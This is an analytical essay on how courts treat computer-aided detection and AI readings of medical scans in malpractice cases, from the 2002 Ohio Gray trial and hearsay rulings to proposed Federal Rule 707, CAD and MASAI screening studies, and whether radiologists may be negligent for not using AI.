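Diane Gray had a mammogram every year. Dr David D'Andrea read her June 1998 mammogram and saw no sign of cancer, and another radiologist read the next year's as normal. In March 2000, after a lump had appeared, doctors diagnosed breast cancer. Ridley's 2006 news report, *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door*, states that the tumour measured 4.8 cm and had spread to 17 of the 19 lymph nodes surgeons examined. Gray sued in 2001. The radiologist who had read the 1999 film settled, so the trial concerned only the 1998 film. Gray died three months after the verdict, and her executor carried on the appeal.

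The 1998 film showed microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that are usually harmless but can be an early sign of cancer when they form a tight, irregular cluster. Ellen Mendelson testified for Gray that the deposits formed such a cluster and that the standard of care required D'Andrea to call Gray back for magnified views. Gray's other expert, Wendy Shaw, would also have called her back. Hindsight weakened both experts' evidence. Mendelson had looked at the 1999 and 2000 films before she saw the original 1998 film. Shaw had noted nothing suspicious on the 1998 film until she saw later films with a tumour in the same area, and she could not say that D'Andrea had fallen below the standard. James Simpson, for the defence, had read the films in date order. He agreed that there were calcifications but thought they were very probably benign.

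The defence also called Michael Ulissey, the radiologist who had tried CAD on nearly 13,000 screening mammograms. He had digitised the 1998 film and run it through a CAD system, which marked neither breast. He told the jury that CAD was a generally accepted aid but that the standard of care did not require it. Ulissey has written that the first CAD unit for mammography went on sale in June 1998, the month of Gray's mammogram, so the standard could hardly have required it then. He also testified that when the system leaves a calcium deposit unmarked, the film has a "greater than a 99% chance" of containing no malignant calcium. He added his own opinion that this film contained none.

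The jury found for D'Andrea. AuntMinnie's *CAD marks* (2005) notes that no one knows how much the software contributed to the verdict. On appeal, Gray's side argued only that the trial judge should not have let Ulissey testify about the CAD result.

### Why a machine's output is not hearsay

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Gray's lawyers argued that the CAD result was hearsay because a film without marks amounted to an assertion that nothing on it looked malignant, and they had no one to question about that assertion.

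Judge Kenneth Rocco, writing for a three-judge panel, accepted that the absence of a mark could count as an assertion. But Ohio's hearsay rule covers only assertions by a "person", which a CAD device is not. He distinguished CAD from a computer that searches a database, because the accuracy of such a search depends on whoever compiled the data. CAD had performed its own calculations on information from the X-ray. Rocco compared this with caller identification, where the telephone system generates the number instead of repeating a person's earlier observation. Ulissey's testimony was not hearsay either, because he was describing under oath what he had seen on the screen.

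In a footnote that limits this holding, Rocco pointed out that no person had recorded the CAD result outside court, for example in a report. Radiologists now often record such results. If a radiologist dictates that the AI found no haemorrhage, that sentence is a person's out-of-court statement, so the hearsay rule applies. It will usually reach the jury anyway, because the rule has an exception for records that an organisation keeps in the ordinary course of its work.

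A lawyer might also object that a deep neural network, which learns from images that people have labelled, only repeats those people's judgments. The argument seems weak, because the network does not look up anyone's opinion of this patient's scan but calculates a score for it, and perhaps nobody has labelled that scan. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has reached the same result more simply. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in a report to the judiciary's senior rules committee that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

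Under that reasoning, the hearsay rule does not exclude machine output. But lawyers usually expose a bad witness by cross-examining them, and they cannot cross-examine software, so the court needs another way to find out how often the software is wrong.

### The question the judges did not answer

Under Ohio's rule on expert evidence, when an expert reports the result of a test, the theory behind the test must be objectively verifiable, the procedure must reliably implement that theory, and the expert must have carried out the particular test in a way that would give an accurate result. Gray's side argued on appeal that Ulissey had shown none of these things.

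They had not said so at trial. Before Ulissey testified, Gray's lawyers questioned him and objected that his evidence was hearsay and that CAD was not part of the standard of care in 1998. The appeal judges dismissed the second objection as irrelevant. This must be right, since evidence about what a film shows can come from a method the radiologist had no duty to use, such as a biopsy taken two years later.

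Because nobody had raised the issue of reliability in time, the judges asked only whether admitting the testimony was "plain error". In Ohio, that means a very rare mistake, serious enough to cause a manifest miscarriage of justice and damage public confidence in the courts. The judges found no such error. Gray's own experts had admitted that knowing about the later cancer affected their reading, and Simpson had reviewed the film before he learned of the cancer, so the jury might well have reached the same verdict without Ulissey's testimony. The judges did not decide whether the trial judge should have excluded the CAD evidence, which Rocco called "a conclusion we do not reach".

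The defence side later drew a broader conclusion from the decision. In January 2006 the American Journal of Roentgenology published an article on the case by the radiologist R. James Brenner with Ulissey and Ronald Wilt, who had been defence counsel. Ridley reports that they read the case as an appellate court's affirmation that CAD results could be used as reliable supporting evidence, though not as proof, of what a reasonable radiologist would do. They described CAD as "sufficient to support the reliability and probative value" of a defence expert's testimony.

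The article is right that the jury heard the evidence, that the verdict stood, and that courts elsewhere may look to the reasoning. But the judges never found CAD reliable. They expressly left that question open, so *Gray* does not support the article's reading on this point, or a lawyer who cites the case for CAD's reliability. Two of the article's three authors had helped to win the case, which is a good reason to check their reading against the opinion.

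### What "greater than a 99% chance" is worth

A timely objection might have drawn attention to Ulissey's figure, which can be perfectly true and still say almost nothing about Diane Gray.

Suppose that 10,000 women have screening mammograms, that 50 of them (0.5%) have cancer, and that a coin flip, instead of the CAD system, decides whether each film is marked. About 5,000 films go unmarked, and about 25 of these belong to women with cancer. The other 4,975, or 99.5%, are free of cancer. The coin meets Ulissey's standard without anyone looking at a film, because cancer is rare among women who come for screening and nearly any group of them will be more than 99% cancer-free.

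What matters is how far the missing mark changes the odds. Let *p* be the chance of cancer before anyone runs the software. Then

chance of cancer after no mark = (1 − sensitivity) × *p* / [(1 − sensitivity) × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*)].

This is the false omission rate for cases with that starting chance. Suppose, for example, that a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. The absence of a mark then divides the odds of cancer by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6), whatever they were before, while the coin doesn't change them.

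| Chance of cancer before the test | After no mark, software | After no mark, coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 14% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% |

The software is therefore much better than chance, but its result is not enough on its own. If the disputed spot had even odds of being malignant, a missing mark leaves a 14% chance of cancer. Even with perfect specificity, meaning that the software never marked a healthy film, the chance would still be 9%. In 2005 Gerald Kolb, a consultant on breast centres, told AuntMinnie that CAD was about 97% effective at identifying cancerous areas. With that sensitivity and the same specificity of 60%, the chance of cancer would be about 5%. To bring it below 1%, the software would have to catch more than 99% of cancers.

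So Ulissey's figure fits the disputed spot only if the starting chance was low, below about 6% for the system in the table. Simpson thought it was low, Mendelson thought it was high, and the jury had to decide between them. An expert who applies the screening average to a spot that another expert calls suspicious assumes the other expert is wrong. Gray also developed a tumour in the same area within two years. Jurors must disregard that when deciding what D'Andrea should have done in 1998, but it bears directly on whether the film contained malignant calcium, the subject of the 99% claim.

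A missing mark might also be used in a way closer to the one Ridley attributes to the defence. The expert presented CAD as a tool for judging whether it had been reasonable not to call Gray back. The inference is that if software built to find suspicious calcifications passed over these, a careful radiologist might have too. This doesn't depend on whether the spot was cancer, but it does assume that radiologists and software tend to miss the same things. Brenner himself told AuntMinnie that studies had repeatedly shown CAD missing cancers that radiologists can identify. He also said that most CAD programs did best with clustered calcifications and less well with masses, so a missing mark probably meant more on Gray's film than it would on one with a faint mass. A court would still need to know what share of competent radiologists detect the calcifications that the software leaves unmarked.

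### Whether to keep the marks

Ulissey could analyse Gray's film years later because the hospital still had it. When a radiologist uses software during the original reading, the marks it shows on the screen are another piece of evidence. In 2005, AuntMinnie asked radiologists, lawyers and an insurer whether to save those marks. No law or professional standard required it. An engineer at the CAD maker R2 Technology believed that radiologists had already discarded more than eight million CAD results.

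Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified as an expert in malpractice cases, recommended keeping the software's marks, since a missing record can suggest that the radiologist is hiding something. A saved record may also show that the software missed the cancer. Even a radiologist who wrongly dismissed a mark was, in Freedman's view, better off defending that mistake than missing data. Brenner warned that if a radiologist had destroyed the marks, a plaintiff would allege spoliation, the destruction of evidence the other side may need, and that juries react badly to this.

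Leonard Berlin, a radiologist and writer on malpractice, took the other side. He thought radiologists should state in their reports that they had used CAD, and could then discard the marks. He expected a jury to assume that the radiologist had erred if a mark coincided with a later cancer. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, worried that CAD did not always give the same result twice, even with the same film, software version and digitiser. He imagined a faint calcification that the software marked in only one of several runs. A radiologist who kept the printout from that run might be unable to prove years later that the mark was an exception.

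Greeson's example is a good reason not to read much into a single mark, but it is a weak reason to discard the marks. If results vary between runs or versions, no one can reconstruct them later, so the original output is the only evidence of what the radiologist had on the screen. Digital imaging does away with the digitiser, but old results can still be hard to reproduce. Kolb explained that most CAD systems worked on the raw image, while a practice might store only the processed one, and that an old result could be reproduced only if the same version of the software was still available. Makers of current AI products also release new versions, and a trial may take place years after the scan.

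The law gives limited guidance. American courts generally expect a party to preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Routine deletion under a fixed policy is usually safe until then but risky afterward. Freedman advised practices to adopt a written policy, record the reasons for it and follow it every time, because saving only some marks would look bad in court. A useful record today would also include the software version, the threshold for a flag and the time the result reached the radiologist, since a flag that arrived after dictation is not evidence of how carefully the radiologist read the scan.

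### New software on old scans

Either side can now do what the defence did in *Gray*, with far better tools. A patient's lawyer can run a 2026 product on a CT from 2022 and show the jury a coloured patch over the tumour. The radiologist's lawyer can run a product that does not flag the same scan.

Such a test has an advantage over a human expert because nobody needs to tell the software how the patient fared. That removes the most obvious source of hindsight bias, but not all of it. A person still chooses which scan to analyse and at what threshold, and the developer could even have trained the network on that same scan, labelled with the later diagnosis. A lawyer should ask about this before calling the result blind.

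Selection is a bigger problem, because American procedure generally lets a party withhold the opinion of an expert it consulted but does not call at trial. If the CAD system had marked the calcifications on Gray's film, D'Andrea's lawyer would have had no reason to call Ulissey to say so. A favourable result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears when the jury would never have heard about an unfavourable one.

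The effect grows with the number of products a lawyer can try. Suppose each of five products misses 10% of cancers and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one leaves a real cancer unmarked, which would help the defense, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If each product has a specificity of 60%, the chance that at least one marks a healthy scan, which would help the plaintiff, is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Real products probably share many of their errors, which would lower both figures, but the jury should still know how many products the lawyer tried.

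A flag from newer software can help show that the abnormality was present in the image data. It doesn't show that a competent radiologist in 2022 would have noticed it, because the software may detect patterns that no radiologist can see. The standard of care is the one that applied when the image was read, and a product that didn't exist then cannot raise it.

Courts could deal with most of these problems by treating the software like a blinded human reader. The parties would agree on the product, version and threshold in advance, mix the disputed scan with comparable scans from other patients, and disclose every run. The test would then also measure the software's error rates on scans like the one in dispute. If only one side wanted the test, it could follow the same steps and offer the full record. A judge would have good reason to give little weight to a single undocumented run.

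### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* standard, after the 1993 Supreme Court decision it developed from. Furman's report confirms that Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness relies on AI to reach a conclusion. If Ulissey had testified in federal court and a party had objected in time, the judge would have had to examine the CAD system's reliability under the existing rule.

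Rule 702 refers to witnesses, so it does not clearly apply to machine output that a party offers without an expert. For example, a technician might testify only to having pressed the button, or a hospital might certify a printout as the product of an accurate process. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to fill this gap. The original wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if a witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments".

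The committee published this draft in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem yet that needed solving, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit such output without an expert to explain it.

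In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and redrafted it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything a machine generates, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. Furman mentions that commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests. For medical imaging, such tests would be of limited use unless their mix of healthy and diseased scans resembled the local mix.

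The redraft has not become law and may never. The senior rules committee sent it back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years. Lexvisio (2026) reported in August that the committee had scheduled a small conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says of the judiciary's attempts to write rules for AI in general that officials are "inching toward mothballing the prominent project".

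Its failure would matter less in malpractice cases than in criminal ones. Patients bring most malpractice claims in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence, though many states model theirs on the federal ones. These claims also nearly always involve radiologists as expert witnesses, and Rule 702 or its state equivalent already covers their use of software.

The most likely exception is a hospital's log showing that software flagged the scan. A patient might offer the log through a records clerk, with no expert on the software. If the patient uses it to prove that the scan showed a bleed, the flag must be accurate, and the concern about reliability applies in full. The software's accuracy matters much less if the patient is proving only that the radiologist received a warning and did not look again, though the log must still be genuine. Jurors may find it hard to separate these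 two purposes, because a warning that turned out to be right will look like one that the radiologist should have believed.

### The search for AI lawsuits

Brenner, Ulissey and Wilt wrote in 2006 that it was "only a matter of time" before other state courts tested the admissibility of CAD. Twenty years later there is still very little to report. Healthcare Brew (2025) found no notable malpractice suits over AI as of April 2025, and a commentator quoted by MDedge said that lawyers were "not seeing even a few" yet. In its review *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells finds "little case law" on injuries that patients attribute to AI tools. The only case the review names, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, concerned a software developer's duties, not the evidential value of a computer's reading.

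One recent suit appears to involve a computer's reading of a scan. In July 2023 Sean Clifford, then 37, paid $2,500 for a whole-body MRI from Prenuvo, a company that sells them directly to the public. The report described the blood vessels of his brain as normal. In March 2024 he had a severe stroke that left him partly paralysed. His lawyers say that the scan showed a 60% narrowing of the artery involved, and that treatment would have prevented the stroke. Rohrlich (2024), in *Patient sues Kim Kardashian-endorsed MRI company for allegedly missing ‘obvious’ stroke signs*, called the scan "AI-assisted".

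The allegations that the court and the press have described are about people. In a December order in *Clifford v Weiner* (2025), Judge John Kelley of the Supreme Court, New York County, described the crux of the case as the radiologist William Weiner's misinterpretation of the MRI. The order does not mention AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise describes a complaint that a contracted doctor missed the signs of a coming stroke. Clifford also pleads strict products liability, which could in principle reach software, but the order does not identify the product. The company has denied the allegations, according to Radiology Business' *Whole-body MRI provider Prenuvo loses bid to limit damages*.

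Kelley had to decide only which state's law applied. Prenuvo argued for California's, which caps some malpractice damages, because Clifford had signed an agreement that chose it. The judge held that the clause covered only Clifford's claim for breach of contract. From what is known so far, *Clifford* is an ordinary claim about a missed finding, against a company in a field where AI is widely used. That could change if evidence exchanged by the parties shows that software analysed the scan.

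Stempniak's *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* describes a similar suit, filed in Georgia in 2026. Tammy Carnley arrived at a hospital in October 2024 with signs of a stroke. Her lawyers blame a misread CT and an emergency physician who did not immediately order a scan of her blood vessels or arrange a transfer. Stroke is the main use of AI in American neuroradiology departments, so software may well have analysed a scan like hers, but the reported claims are against the doctors and institutions.

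Reported cases are scarce, probably because some disputes end in confidential settlements and many of the scans that current AI products have analysed are too recent to have led to a judgment. Patients may also not know that software was involved, since a radiology report need not mention that it flagged anything, and a lawyer who doesn't know about the software can't ask for its output. The few reported cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI contributes to a misreading.

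A widely repeated statistic, that malpractice claims involving AI rose by 14% between 2022 and 2024, seems to point the other way. Enjuris' *Who's Liable When AI Makes a Medical Mistake?*, a page on a legal marketing site, gives the figure without a source and calls the increase "dramatic". The figure goes back at least to September 2025, when Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* attributed it to "internal insurer data". That article does not name an insurer, give the number of claims or explain what "involving AI tools" means.

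The percentage is nearly useless without the number of claims, because a rise from seven to eight would be a 14% increase. Insurers may also count demands and notices that never become lawsuits, so the figure could be correct even if no court had yet heard an AI case. It cannot show that AI is causing more injuries or that courts are seeing many such claims.

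## Can a radiologist be negligent for not using the software?

At the *Gray* trial in 2002, the radiologist's expert told the jury that the standard of care did not require CAD. Eleven years later, about 80% of the breast radiologists who answered a small survey thought that it did. The main change over those years was in radiologists' everyday practice, and in medicine a change in practice can be enough to create a duty.

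### How a technology becomes part of the standard of care

American courts traditionally judged a doctor by what the average competent colleague did, according to Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). This gave doctors more protection than businesses, which usually cannot defend themselves against a negligence claim by showing that their competitors were just as careless. Under this custom rule, doctors may go without a new technology until most of their specialty has adopted it, after which not using it becomes a legal risk.

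What courts expect of doctors can change quickly. In 1910 a court in Washington State held that a doctor's failure to take an X-ray did not by itself entitle a patient to win, because witnesses had said that doctors took X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". In 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim.

Professional guidelines can speed up a technology's acceptance as the standard of care, since an expert witness can cite them instead of relying on personal experience. A working group of the American Heart Association endorsed automated defibrillators in 1988, only about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. That endorsement made them the standard of care for first responders. However, a guideline is not a statute, and the other side can argue that it was out of date or did not fit the patient.

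Doctors can also keep following a custom after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the fetal heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. As Froomkin and colleagues recount, later studies undermined these predictions, but hospitals kept using the monitors in about 85% of American births and juries continued to find for plaintiffs. A doctor who stopped using the monitor when others did not would have had to explain to a jury why other doctors still used it.

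### When a court finds the whole custom too low

A court can find a whole trade's usual practice negligent. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast in 1928, and neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Coastal carriers had no settled custom of carrying radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

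Hand later turned the idea into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. A radio was cheap and a lost barge was not.

The best-known medical counterpart is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which a simple eye-pressure test can detect. Her ophthalmologists had not tested her in time because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The Supreme Court of Washington cited *The T.J. Hooper* and found them negligent even though they had followed the custom. The judges thought the test was so cheap and the harm so grave that the profession's standard could not excuse failing to give it.

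No other court followed *Helling* directly, possibly because routine testing could produce so many false alarms. The judges accepted that only about one person in 25,000 under 40 has glaucoma. If the pressure test wrongly flagged just 1% of healthy patients, doctors would have to follow up some 250 false alarms for each real case. The court counted the cost of the test but not of the follow-up. Judges rarely have the knowledge to do this calculation well. They also have less reason to distrust doctors than to distrust tug owners. A tug owner saves money by not buying a radio, whereas American doctors are often paid for each extra test, so a profession that declines to test is probably not trying to save money.

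Even so, the custom rule has weakened. Froomkin and colleagues cite a count from 2000 in which a dozen states had expressly stopped deferring to medical custom and nine others had restated their standard as that of a reasonable physician. By 2009 almost half the states had an objective standard of reasonable care. In those states a patient may argue that radiologists in general should have adopted a product sooner, though jurors will still hear what most radiologists do and probably give it weight. In England a patient would have to show that working without the software fails the *Bolitho* requirement of logic.

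### Three large studies of CAD

CAD for mammography is the obvious precedent for today's AI, because nearly the whole profession adopted it before anyone knew whether it worked in ordinary practice. According to MDedge, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues called the evidence of clinical benefit during CAD's rapid spread only "tentative". They thought it spread so quickly partly because the FDA had approved it and insurers paid for it.

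The first study by Fenton's group, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare results before and after. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The share of positive readings that turned out to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%.

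The first study covered only seven facilities, and their radiologists were new to the software. The group's second study, in 2011, was much larger, with more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities, MDedge reported. Specificity was again lower with CAD, and radiologists found about the same share of invasive cancers with or without it, according to *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011). CAD also did not lead to earlier diagnosis, since the cancers were of similar size and stage in both groups.

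By then digital mammography was replacing film, and CAD might still have done better on digital images. Constance Lehman and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 323,973 women whose digital mammograms dated from 2003 to 2009. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms through training* gives their results as a sensitivity of 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and a specificity of 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. These differences are tiny, and sensitivity was lower with CAD. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that, in an editorial on the results, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD.

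None of the three studies assigned women to CAD at random, so facilities that bought it may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. Smaller studies, including Ulissey's, had also favoured the software. A 2008 study led by Gromet found that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls (women called back for more tests), according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Fenton's group suggested that the findings might conflict because radiologists in everyday practice may not follow the instructions for CAD as strictly as those in a trial, Diagnostic Imaging reported. A reader who skips the careful first look and goes straight to the marks may lose as much accuracy as the marks add. Performance in everyday practice is what matters legally, because that is the care a patient would have received.

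### The survey of breast radiologists

In 2013, Jonathan Mezrich, a radiologist and lawyer, and Eliot Siegel, a radiologist, surveyed their colleagues about CAD. The Society of Breast Imaging linked to the survey on its website, the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging sent it to subscribers, and 45 people responded. *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (Mezrich and Siegel, 2013) reports that 91.1% always used CAD in screening, and 79.5% considered it the standard of care when combined with their own analysis.

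Diagnostic Imaging's *The State of CAD for Mammography* reports that 87% of the same respondents said radiologists would give the same level of care without CAD. About half rarely or never relied on its findings, and 62% rarely or never changed a reading because of it. Since 80% thought the standard of care included CAD, at least 67% must have held that view while also thinking that CAD made no difference to the level of care.

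Even if the 45 volunteers had been a random sample, the true share who called CAD the standard of care could have been anywhere from about 65% to 89%. People who answer a survey on legal risk may also worry about it more than most. But the respondents' two opinions agree with better evidence, since nearly everyone used CAD and the large studies found that it added nothing.

The two opinions also contradict each other less than they appear to. If the standard of care is what competent colleagues do, CAD was part of it by 2013, whether or not it was useful. A patient in a state with this custom rule could have called almost any breast radiologist to testify that it was. In a state where the standard is what a reasonable physician would do, a radiologist without CAD could have cited Fenton's and Lehman's figures in defense. AI tools of doubtful value can become customary in the same way, once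 insurers pay for them and doctors fear being the only ones without them.

The need to prove causation gives radiologists some protection in either kind of state. A patient whose radiologist did not use CAD must prove that using it would probably have led to an earlier diagnosis. She could run CAD on her old film and show that it marks the tumour, but she would also have to show that the radiologist would have acted on the mark. Most radiologists surveyed rarely or never acted on CAD marks.

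### Better evidence for AI in breast screening

Unlike CAD during its rise, current AI has a large randomised trial with good results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

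An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. Results for the whole trial were stronger. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI cut their reading by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts.

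Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (2026), report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

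The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse than two readers. AI-supported reading met that standard, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% worse. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no difference. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, and a plaintiff's lawyer may well quote that figure. The firmer finding is that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

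Programmes in Germany and Denmark have found similar gains without randomising. In the table, the cancer counts for both countries come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the recall comparison comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that pooled many studies.

| | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Recalls with AI, relative to without |
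|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (randomised) | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8% more |
| PRAIM, Germany (463,094 women) | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3% fewer |
| Danish programme | 7.0 | 8.2 | 20% fewer |

The differences in recalls for Sweden and Germany could be due to chance, but AI raised recalls by 13% in a Spanish programme and cut them by 21% in an American practice. The review concludes that the effect on recalls, like the saving in work, depends on the chosen threshold and how a programme settles disagreements, not on the algorithm. A hospital that buys the software used in Sweden but sets it up differently may therefore get different results.

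In November 2026, England launched EDITH, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Two radiologists now read each screening mammogram there, and at least one still will during the trial. The National Health Service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the present method, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. An English radiologist who reads without AI today is following national practice, and it would be hard to call that practice illogical while the health service is testing the alternative.

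### Missed liver tumours on CT

*Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence for AI that flags findings in breast screening and colonoscopy. The evidence is promising but weaker for other scans, including most of the CT and MRI scans that radiologists read.

Reports in October 2026 described AI detecting liver tumours that radiologists had missed. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind those reports, describes a system called LiON. The researchers trained it on CT scans from 6,443 patients, tested it on existing scans from 22,251 others, and then used it as an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. Given a random patient with a malignant tumour and a random patient without one, LiON gives the first a higher score about 95% of the time.

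In that last group, LiON and the doctors working together found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant, and radiologists amended 37 reports. That is about one overlooked malignancy for every 690 patients, which is impressive because their scans had already gone through the ordinary process. But the trial had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the 15 tumours doctors would soon have found anyway, or whether finding them sooner helped the patients. A second human reader might also have found some of them.

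An experiment with six radiologists suggests a more modest benefit for detecting liver metastases. The radiologists read CT scans of 277 patients with colorectal cancer, with and without AI, and the AI raised the share of metastases they detected from 62.5% to 66.8%, according to *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI in detecting colorectal liver metastases*.

Shengjing Hospital's randomised trial with 40,000 patients should give a better answer. Its registry entry, *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT* (2026), gives December 2027 as the completion date. Radiologists will save an unaided opinion before seeing the AI's result, and must then record whether they accept each important suggestion, documentation that would also be very useful in a lawsuit.

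### Could a patient win today?

Suppose an American radiologist reads a mammogram in 2026 without AI and misses a cancer, and the patient argues that a competent radiologist would have used AI.

In a state where professional custom sets the standard of care, the plaintiff will probably fail. About 47% of the breast radiologists in one recent survey used AI for cancer detection, which is not yet a settled custom. Professional guidance does not clearly help her either. The European panel says the Swedish results confirm the role of AI-supported reading "in the future of screening mammography", and the trial's paper says it "may be considered" for clinical practice. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging*. An expert could cite all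 of this as support for AI, but it hardly proves a duty to use it.

Her argument is better in a state that asks what was reasonable. A profession in which half use a device is much like the tugs, of which Hand wrote that "some had them, some did not". She would also fare better under his formula with AI than with CAD. In MASAI, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 700 screened. If the software cost $20 per mammogram (a made-up price), each additional cancer would cost about $14,000 to find, plus the cost of any extra recalls. Many jurors would think that worth paying. Fenton's first study of CAD found some 30 extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy women and no gain in accuracy.

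The radiologist has a good reply. MASAI did not test what the patient says he should have done. It compared one or two readers using AI with two readers working without it. American radiologists usually read alone, and no arm of the trial consisted of single readers without AI. It is reasonable to infer that AI would help a single reader, since two readers generally find more cancers than one and AI-supported reading did at least as well as two, but how much it would help is uncertain. American radiologists also recall far more women than those in the trial did, so extra marks from the software could do more harm. The trial used mammography machines from one maker, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports, and a single AI product, Transpara, so its results are weak evidence about whatever product the radiologist's hospital might have bought.

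Even if the jury finds a breach, the trial's averages cannot prove causation. Ordinary reading by two readers missed 26.2% of the cancers in MASAI, and AI-supported reading missed 19.5%. If AI-supported reading caught every cancer that ordinary reading did, it would have caught only about a quarter of those that ordinary reading missed (6.7 ÷ 26.2). A patient has to show that the software would more likely than not have caught her cancer. She would need to run it on her own mammogram, which raises the problems of choosing a product and a threshold that arise when lawyers test old scans.

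All this concerns software the radiologist did not have, and the hospital often decides what to buy. A radiologist who switches off a product that the department has installed and expects everyone to use is in a much weaker position, because the relevant custom is then that of the department and using the software adds almost no burden.

### Will the law make the machine compulsory?

Froomkin and colleagues think the patient will eventually win, and that this may have bad consequences. They assume AI will become measurably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, making significantly fewer errors of one type and no more of the other. They argue that malpractice law will then require its use, quickly in states with a reasonable-care standard and somewhat later where doctors are still judged by customary practice. They expect little resistance, because a hospital can send images to software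 running anywhere and does not have to buy a machine or retrain its surgeons.

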